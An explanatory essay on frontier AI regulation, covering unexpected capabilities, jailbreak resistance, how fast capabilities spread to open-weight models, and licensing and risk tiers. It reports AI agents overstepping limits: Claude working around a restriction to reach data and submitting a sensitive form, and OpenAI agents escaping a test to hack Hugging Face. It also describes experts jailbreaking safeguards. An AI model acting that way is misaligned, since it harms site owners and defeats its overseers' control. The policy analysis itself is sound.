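# The proliferation problem in frontier AI regulation

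## The 2023 white paper and its three problems

Frontier AI regulation means rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, not for particular uses of AI such as policing or medical diagnosis. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, bases its case for such rules on three problems. First, dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone expecting or noticing them. Second, it is hard to keep a model in public use from causing harm. Third, capabilities spread quickly from the first developer to others, some of whom are beyond any regulator's reach.

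The white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, came out in July 2023 with 24 listed authors. Markus Anderljung, the lead author, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation; the others came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft, all companies that the proposed rules might cover. A notice below the names says that authorship does not mean endorsing every claim and does not commit anyone's employer. A contribution could be as small as giving detailed feedback or attending a workshop on the draft. In their summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager themselves brought up the company authors and called suspicion of bias healthy. It would be a mistake to cite the paper's proposal as the companies' position or as the agreed view of 24 experts, because the authors disagreed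 on some points, including what "frontier AI" should mean.

### What counts as frontier AI

A foundation model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and let others use the model only through a service. This is called a closed model. If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, it is an open-weight model. Anderljung and colleagues call such models "open-source" even when a licence restricts their use, which is a looser use of the term than is common among programmers.

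*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Severe risks are those of serious physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or by accident. Examples include a model that enables a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, one that enables catastrophic cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deception. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Someone who builds a program to search for toxic molecules, for example, can foresee the harm, and more targeted law can deal with that person.

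The word "could" matters because it includes models whose dangers are unproven. The white paper did not treat any model in use in 2023 as having capabilities of this kind. But much of what it asked developers to do, such as testing before release, has to happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so a rule limited to models already shown to be dangerous would come too late. The paper therefore asked regulators to assume that the next generation might have such capabilities.

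This choice leaves the definition without a clear boundary, and the white paper acknowledged that it was too imprecise for a statute. It suggested training compute as a proxy, with a possible threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations. That much computing alone would have cost roughly $100 million or more at the time. Developers can calculate this number before training starts, but as algorithms improve, models below the threshold will become more capable. Some of the paper's 24 authors preferred to define frontier AI as any attempt to exceed existing capabilities, which would mean the regulator didn't have to estimate a model's danger before deciding whether the rules apply to it.

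### The unexpected capabilities problem

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss fairly well, because loss falls smoothly as the model, its data and its computing budget grow. Loss is roughly the model's error rate on its training task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Particular skills are harder to forecast. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, where language models had performed poorly up to some size and then improved abruptly.

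A model can also gain capabilities after its release. Customers fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. Users find better ways to phrase questions; asking a model to reason step by step, for example, turned out to improve its answers. Programmers connect it to search engines and other tools. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, indicates how large these gains can be. In late 2024, the best outside software for steering a model through a task raised average success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% over the best models with a minimal set-up. On the institute's own cybersecurity tasks, two weeks of work on such software added nearly ten percentage points to the score of an unchanged model.

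Testing helps with this only up to a point, because it is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, uses lying as an example. One lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but a hundred tests without a lie only show how it behaves in those hundred situations. Testers also don't have a complete list of what a general-purpose model might be able to do.

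### Are the sudden jumps real?

Sudden jumps are the best-known part of the problem and also the most disputed. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that these jumps are mostly a "mirage" produced by the way researchers score their tests. To see how scoring could produce a jump, suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about one problem in a thousand. At 80% per step it solves 11% of them, and at 95% it solves 60%. The score stays near zero and then shoots up, even though the underlying skill has grown steadily. Scores with partial credit, or the probabilities that the model gives to the right words, would have shown the improvement earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this objection alongside the original claim.

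Anderljung and colleagues answered this objection in an appendix. They wrote that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, because people care whether a car crashes and whether the answer to a sum is correct. They added that although some smoother measure may predict the score, nobody knows beforehand which one. For example, an answer could count as less wrong when it is numerically close, or when it results from a single slip such as multiplying instead of dividing, and these choices lead to different forecasts. This is a decent reply, but it only defends the claim that forecasters can fail to predict a new skill, which is weaker than the disputed claim that the skill itself jumps.

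Some later results suggest that certain jumps are more than a scoring effect. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, including French-to-English translation, where performance rose sharply even when answers received partial credit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear once the training loss drops below a certain level, and that the turning point remains under smoother measures.

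An experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) fits neither camp. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, and then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many model sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. They saw the same split when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture containing multiple-choice questions. One group scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at or above chance. A model three times as large consistently scored at or above chance. The split remained under continuous measures, so scoring alone could not explain it. The probability that a run would succeed changed gradually with model size.

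These were toy models and partly reset ones, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times. A developer normally trains its largest model once. If the pattern does carry over to frontier models, a skill may be missing from the smaller trial versions by luck, so safety tests on those versions would be weak evidence about the full-size model.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. Sudden jumps were one of five irregular patterns among the other 61%. In some of those tasks larger models did worse, and in others there was no trend at all. The results also depended on the set-up, since one test of common-sense reasoning gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and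 colleagues, 2026) reports that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity without removing it, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes predicting task performance as an open challenge.

The sceptics have a stronger case about capability in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that averages over many tasks tend not to jump, and that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare. On most tasks where researchers had reported a jump, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points. But a single skill could still improve by a large amount, and a dangerous capability may require only one skill.

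So a regulator probably should not plan around a model that becomes vastly better at everything overnight. The white paper's argument requires only that nobody can reliably predict, before training, which particular skills a model will have, and the evidence since 2023 supports that. The dispute has no bearing on capabilities that users add after release or that testers fail to find.

### The deployment safety problem

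Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons why it is difficult to keep a model from doing harm even when its developer knows what it can do. Developers struggle to specify exactly what they want from a model and to make sure it behaves accordingly, so it can cause harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users have found ways around the refusals, known as jailbreaks. And very often the harm depends on context that the developer usually cannot see. The same skill at writing copy serves a company's internal newsletter and a propagandist, and an altered photograph of someone may be an art project or harassment, depending on whether that person agreed to it.

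The UK AI Security Institute has measured how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. They compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the later one. The later system also required the expert to develop a new attack, whereas a publicly known weakness had been enough for the earlier one.

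This is real progress, but the evidence comes from comparing only two systems in one of the most heavily defended categories. Outside biology, the testers often found jailbreaks much more easily, and some recent systems still gave way to basic, widely available ones. The institute also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance seemed to depend instead on how much effort a company put into its defences. The testers eventually got through on every system they tried. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours would take a novice far longer, which will stop many casual users, but a well-resourced group can put in the time.

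AI accidents can happen without an attacker. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

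### Proliferation, and how the problems combine

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so many more people could misuse one than could build it. The proliferation problem is that open release, theft or reproduction by another developer can quickly give those people the model's capabilities, and some of them are criminals or hostile governments that no regulator can hold to account.

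Each problem makes the others worse. Safeguards work best against dangers that somebody has thought of. If testers overlook a capability in any model, closed or open, the developer has no particular reason to train the model to refuse the relevant requests or to watch for them, so any protection is accidental.

Proliferation then removes the chance to correct the mistake. A developer might test a model, find nothing alarming and release it, only for someone to discover half a year later that it can do something dangerous when connected to new tools. If the model is closed, the developer can still add a filter, restrict access or withdraw it, but it can do none of these things to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people who hold the weights can cheaply remove trained-in refusals and switch off any monitoring, and that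 the original developer cannot patch weaknesses discovered later. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that people may learn how important it was to contain a model only after it has spread.

*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that releasing models step by step to real users had been one of the main ways of finding out what the models could do. But wide use can also put a dangerous capability in the wrong hands, a tension the paper only partly resolved. Gradual release through a service the developer controls reduces this risk, because the developer can discover the capability while it can still restrict access. It does not prevent theft, which can happen before any release.

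The white paper concluded from this combination that rules for particular sectors would not be enough. Regulators can easily identify and supervise a hospital or a power company, but an unforeseen capability may end up with a user nobody anticipated. The paper proposed involving regulators during a model's development, at its release and afterwards.

Later policy writing adopted the white paper's three problems, though not always its remedies. CFG organized a three-part series around unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation. In the first part, CFG warned against safety regimes that rely on testing for specific capabilities, and suggested liability rules, hardware controls and internationally supervised research facilities as additional protection.

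## Estimating how fast a dangerous capability will spread

The cost of training a frontier model has risen well above the tens of millions of dollars that Anderljung and colleagues estimated in their 2023 white paper, while running one is still cheap. They based that figure on estimates of computing costs alone, because nobody had published a total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since made what it calls a speculative estimate that xAI used 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. At the white paper's price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, the run would have cost about half a billion dollars, or less if computing had become cheaper by then.

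The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paid far less to use such models. It had them attack a simulated company network for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). An attempt using 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the later GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. They started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

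Hardware is a bigger obstacle than these prices suggest. Anderljung and colleagues noted that frontier models seldom run on consumer machines, so most users need a cloud provider's computing power. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights. At one byte per weight, a copy takes up 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a high-end home graphics card. That keeps the model off most home computers, but a company, a government or an organised criminal group can rent a server to run it. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card also match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

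### Open release, reproduction and theft

Open release spreads a capability fastest, because the developer hands out the weights itself. Anderljung and colleagues described it as common in 2023 and mostly unregulated. Z.ai was slightly more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and in the meantime gave access only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

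Reproduction means that another developer builds a model that performs at least as well. In 2023 others commonly matched or beat a newly announced result within one to two years, even when the first developer kept its weights private. Many of the best models used simple methods and freely available data, so developers often had few technical secrets to protect. Followers can also use much less training compute. In December 2025 the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, level with Grok 4's 147 within the margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed less than a hundredth of the training compute, although its figure for Grok is speculative. Reproduction makes the capability available to everyone only if the second developer publishes its weights or fails to control who uses the model.

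A follower can save further effort by training on an existing model's answers, a method called distillation. This requires asking the model a great many questions, but not access to its weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps) for about half the running cost. thenote.app's summary of that article adds that researchers suspect Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from those two models. Test scores can't settle this, because independent training could produce the same scores. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so any distillation from the public version of GPT-5.5 would have had to take less than eight weeks.

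Restricting access to a closed model should make distillation harder, but it won't stop a rival from training the same skill directly. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that their employer, Anthropic, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it could build cyberattacks. Axios reported that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

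Someone who steals a model gets all of it at once and needs no training run. Anderljung and colleagues expected well-resourced attackers to try harder to steal models as they became more strategically useful and more difficult to build. There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and two security incidents in October 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, reportedly exposed none. But a spy agency that had stolen a model would keep quiet about it, and the victim might never find out. Nobody has measured how long theft takes, so any estimate is mostly guesswork.

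### The white paper's five cases

Anderljung and colleagues illustrated the problem with five examples of spread.

| Original model | What followed | Time | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, NVIDIA's generator of realistic faces | NVIDIA released the model, and others used its pictures for fake social media accounts | Immediate | Open release |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | A group of researchers built and released OpenFold | About 2 years | Reproduction |
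| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | DeepMind built Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months | Reproduction |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms | About 1 week | Leak |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers built Alpaca | About 3 months | Training on another model's outputs |

The times are hard to compare because they start and stop at different events. NVIDIA first described StyleGAN in December 2018 and released it in February 2019, so "immediate" counts from the release. The seven months for Gopher end when DeepMind had developed the model. DeepMind announced it a year later, 19 months after GPT-3. Gopher gave GPT-3's abilities to one more large company, not to the public. The white paper's definition of frontier AI excludes narrow systems such as StyleGAN and AlphaFold 2.

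The Stanford team spent less than $600 to make Alpaca. They used sample answers from another OpenAI model to adapt LLaMA, which Meta had already trained at much greater expense. The low price makes Alpaca look like the most alarming case, but it fell short of ChatGPT, so it doesn't meet the white paper's definition of a reproduction. Alpaca still shows that the routes can reinforce one another, because weights from one company made it cheap to imitate another company's product.

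Anderljung and colleagues called the examples "not necessarily typical" and said that some may be harmless or beneficial. The table also includes only capabilities that did spread. It is good evidence that these routes exist, but estimating a rate requires a measurement that covers many models.

### How researchers calculate lag

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. It includes the time a follower takes to match the leader (reproduction) and then publish the weights (open release). To calculate it, researchers combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model. They plot the best closed score so far against the date, and do the same for open-weight models. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag in months.

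In October 2025 Epoch AI used this method on models from January 2023 onwards and found an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot between cases. An open-weight model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024.

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the first five months of the year and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the two estimates were calculated differently.

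The estimated lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). The 5% rule is generous enough that it can count Kimi K2.6 as level with a model that scored somewhat higher. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

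### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they measure the lag up to different dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the release of the first public closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. The lag at release shows how long defenders had before the latest open-weight model caught up. The running figure shows how long ago the best capability that anyone can download today first appeared in a public closed model, and it grows until the next strong open-weight release.

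The two main estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capabilities differ partly because they count from different dates. AISI compared release dates and found a lag of four to seven months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, October 2026) estimated six to seven months, counting back from October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). They warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Counted to the end of August, when Z.ai's two-week delay was due to end, the lag would have been roughly four to six months.

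The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, either deliberately or because its questions ended up in the training data. Epoch AI acknowledged that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, so its own estimate of the lag may be too low. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often use outside companies to run the open-weight models, and a faulty set-up would lower the scores.

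In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) objected to measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. An old test on which every model gets nearly full marks will make the gap look small, even if the leading models are far ahead on harder work.

Results also depend on the type of task tested. AISI's four-month figure came from 70 short tasks that each tested a particular hacking skill, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from February 2026. The figure of just under seven months came from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks and couldn't tell whether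 a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task. AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap in cyber capabilities seems to have narrowed.

Almost all of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Companies often have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true lag behind the strongest existing models is longer.

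### Lag on an index and lag on one capability

A general index averages over many skills, so it can hide the fact that a model is further behind on some than on others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), but similar in cyber to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). GLM-5.2 was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber when it came out. CAISI still judged it significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed US models, including Opus 4.8, a less dramatic finding than the early press comparison.

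Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a clearer example. Raschka's measure puts it 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. British and American government testers gave it 41 real flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web code, and asked it to turn them into attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target. The best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. A forecast based on the general lag would have wrongly predicted that Kimi K3 had this capability.

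Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on the long network attack, reaching step 17 on average compared with step 11, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading closed models averaged 28.5 steps. So even within cyber, the estimate of how fast a capability will spread depends on whether the concern is attacks on a web browser or on a weakly defended office network.

The better method is to pick the dangerous capability, find the first closed model that has it, and test each strong open-weight model for that capability alone. Fasano and colleagues come close to this. They date the ability to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, which makes the lag for this capability four to five months. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts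 with simple techniques. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but the firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

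The result of three out of 13 also shows that a model can have a capability to varying degrees. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models in Irregular's tests. Yet it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model from June. An analyst has to decide how reliable a capability must be before it counts as dangerous, and a lower threshold gives a shorter lag.

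These estimates are all based on past data. AISI measured its estimate of four to seven months against closed models from before the large jumps of April 2026, and cautioned that it did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. There is no comparable series of measurements for biological weapons or for evading human control, and AISI warned against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities.

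### Finding the shortest route

The measured lag is only one input to an estimate. A capability has spread as soon as any route delivers it, so the time to spread is the shortest of the three:

time to spread = min(open release, reproduction, theft)

Here, reproduction time is the time until someone else matches the model and makes the result available without effective controls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer plans to publish its weights nine months after release, an open-weight rival will match the model after four months, and a thief would need twelve. The capability spreads after four months, and neither cancelling publication nor improving security would delay it. Slowing the rival would delay it by at most five months, because the developer publishes at month nine anyway. If the developer had instead planned to publish after one month, cancelling would delay the spread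 by three months.

The time left to act is the time a dangerous capability takes to spread minus the time it takes to be discovered, and discovery may come late. If testers find the problem three months after release, a four-month lag before the capability spreads leaves one month to warn people and build defences, while a seven-month lag leaves four. Two defensible estimates of the lag can therefore differ fourfold in the time they leave to act. If discovery takes five months and the lag is four, the capability spreads a month before anyone knows about it.

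When estimates are uncertain, it can be worth closing a route that is probably not the shortest. If the rival still takes four months, but there is a one-in-five chance that a thief takes the weights after one month, the average time to spread is 3.4 months. Perfect security would raise that average only to four months, but it would also prevent the one-in-five case in which the capability spreads two months before the testers find the danger.

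An average lag is a poor basis for a deadline because individual lags vary widely. In Raschka's comparison, the lags at release ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. If a danger is discovered after 91 days, a 64-day lag leaves no time, Kimi K3's 95-day lag leaves four days, and Ergo's leaves 84 days.

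## Choosing between standards, reporting duties and licences

If a dangerous capability can spread within months, a regulator who waits for proof of harm will often be too late. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned from the three problems to specific rules in roughly four steps:

1. Nobody can reliably predict which dangerous skills a model will have, and users may unlock more after release. Developers should therefore test a model before they release it and go on testing it afterwards.
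2. Safeguards can fail, and the company that built them may misjudge how well they work. Outside experts should therefore examine the model, and the developer should monitor how people use it.
3. Nobody can take back a capability that has spread. Late correction then achieves little, so some duties must begin during development.
4. A developer doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster, so it may take fewer precautions than the public would want. Governments should therefore make sure that developers follow the rules.

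Testing and monitoring would make sense even if no model ever leaked. But a regulator could then let developers release models fairly freely and order a recall when something went wrong, as with cars that have faulty brakes. The spread of capabilities makes recall unreliable, and without it there would be much less reason to regulate unreleased models. The argument is least developed on the need for government. Anderljung and colleagues said that self-regulation would probably be insufficient but offered little evidence.

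### Why rules for particular sectors leave a gap

Many of the AI rules that governments had passed or proposed by 2023 covered particular settings, such as policing and critical infrastructure. A medical regulator, for example, can require a hospital to check that a model diagnoses patients accurately, but has no reason to check whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen more infectious. A person who wants to do that won't ask a medical regulator for approval. Anderljung and colleagues considered sector rules valuable, but such rules only reach users who belong to a sector and obey its regulator, whereas rules for the developer apply before the model reaches any user.

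The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that Britain has many regulators that each deal with some AI harms but no body that coordinates them, so people harmed by AI may get no redress. A coordinating body could fix that, but it would still have no power over a criminal with a downloaded model.

### The building blocks and the ladder of enforcement

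Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks: safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposes that AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives write the standards together, starting from practices that companies have already tried. Training a frontier model can take several months, so a developer could save copies and test them for dangerous capabilities before the run ends. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment, perhaps every three months, and would need to be able to withdraw the model quickly. A standard might also limit each training run to some multiple of the computing power used to train the largest model known to be safe.

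Regulators can learn about the development of frontier models through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. But a file describing how a model works would be useful to anyone trying to copy it, so Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to collect only the information they need, limit how long they keep it and show it to few people.

The mildest form of enforcement is voluntary certification, in which a company adopts a standard and lets an outside body confirm that it complies. This helps build the expertise that stricter rules would need, but companies can decline to take part. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the UK's AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), cited an incident in July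 in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

A stricter option is a supervisory authority that can demand information, inspect premises, require audits and punish companies that break the rules. It could name offenders publicly, as financial regulators do in cases of market abuse, or fine them. In the worst cases it could bar them from the market. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage and ignores the regulator's instructions. These penalties may deter the next release, but they don't remove weights that are already public.

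The strictest option is a licence, which means that the developer needs permission before it acts.

### A licence to deploy and a licence to develop

Under a licence to deploy, a developer could train a model freely but would need permission to release it widely, just as a drug company can't sell a drug until it has been properly tested. The developer would receive and keep the licence only by meeting the safety standards.

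A licence to develop would apply earlier, while the model is still inside the company. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that few industries work this way and offered two American precedents. Anyone who tests an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, because a test flight can kill people even if the aircraft never goes on sale. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, pass security checks and accept inspections.

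The drug analogy fails for theft, because someone who steals an unapproved drug gets a limited supply, while someone who copies a model's weights can keep using the whole model. If the developer's duties begin only when it applies to release the model, the capability may spread before the regulator can intervene. A licence to develop could require protection against theft before training starts, along with a risk assessment and a register of safety incidents. The pathogen programme is therefore the closer analogy, since possession itself creates the danger.

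No theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed, so this part of the case rests more on a plausible danger than on past incidents. The closest precedent is the LLaMA leak of 2023. Meta had given the weights only to researchers who applied, and a licence for wide deployment might not have covered such a limited release.

The evidence about internal use is better. Developers use models before release, give them to paid testers, and may never release some of them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, pointed out that AI companies' experiments in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. They report that the companies had not released the models involved. A licence to deploy would not have applied to those experiments, but a simple legal duty to contain dangerous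 tests would have. The incidents therefore support rules for development, but they don't show that those rules must include a licence.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing should apply only to the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm, and only if other approaches appear inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers excessively, and they warned against rushing into law before regulators had good tests and expert staff. They did not call for immediate licensing. The cyber results of 2026 make the condition about large-scale harm easier to meet than it was then, but they don't show that weaker rules would be inadequate.

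### The four risk tiers

Whichever form of enforcement a government chooses, somebody has to decide what a developer may do with a model after testing it. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four tiers, each with an example:

| Tier | Assessed risk | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No severe risk, even if users enhance the model | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Release it without extra restrictions |
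| 2 | No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person does, but has no new insights | Release it, keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor it closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| 3 | Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it only with strong safeguards that have passed rigorous tests |
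| 4 | Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | Keep it unreleased, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

A model's tier depends on what is already available. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely. A model could therefore move to a lower tier just because a rival has published a similar one.

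Tier 2 is also awkward to apply, because the suggested 12 months of monitoring is longer than most recent estimates of the lag. An open-weight rival may well match the model before the monitoring ends. The developer also can't post the weights during that time, because high-risk parties could download them.

### The vaccine assistant, closed and open

Suppose the developer of the vaccine assistant in tier 3 offers it as a closed service. The developer can check who its customers are and give vaccine manufacturers more access than anonymous users. It can also block requests about escaping immunity, prevent customers from fine-tuning the model, and watch for suspicious patterns of use. Before release, outside testers try to get past these safeguards. They will probably succeed eventually, as the UK AI Security Institute has with every system it tried, so approval should depend on how much work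 that takes and how fast the developer can respond. If someone finds a new jailbreak after release, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the service.

If the developer instead publishes the weights, the identity checks, refusals and monitoring all fail, and the developer can't recall the copies. The model's capabilities are the same, but nobody can confidently contain the severe risk. By the criteria of Anderljung and colleagues, open release therefore puts the assistant in tier 4, and the developer should not publish the weights.

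The developer could publish a version that never learned how pathogens escape immunity, provided that testers can't restore the skill with further training. It could also delay publication, which Anderljung and colleagues compared with security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. Delay works better for software than for biology, because a company can often send out a patch within weeks, while developing an updated vaccine and giving it to most of the world would take far longer. Keeping the weights private protects the public only until someone steals them or a rival publishes an equivalent model.

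*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers for open-weight models, in which a model's openness depends on its assessed risk and demonstrated safety. It compared developers and jurisdictions and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, so two companies could test the same vaccine assistant today and reach opposite decisions.

### Why a compute threshold wears out

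A regulator also needs a way to decide, preferably before training starts, which models to examine. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it could begin by exempting every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. This rule is simple and objective, and a company that can afford that much computing can generally afford to comply.

The threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth of the threshold. A developer could then train a model with the same dangerous capability without being subject to the rule.

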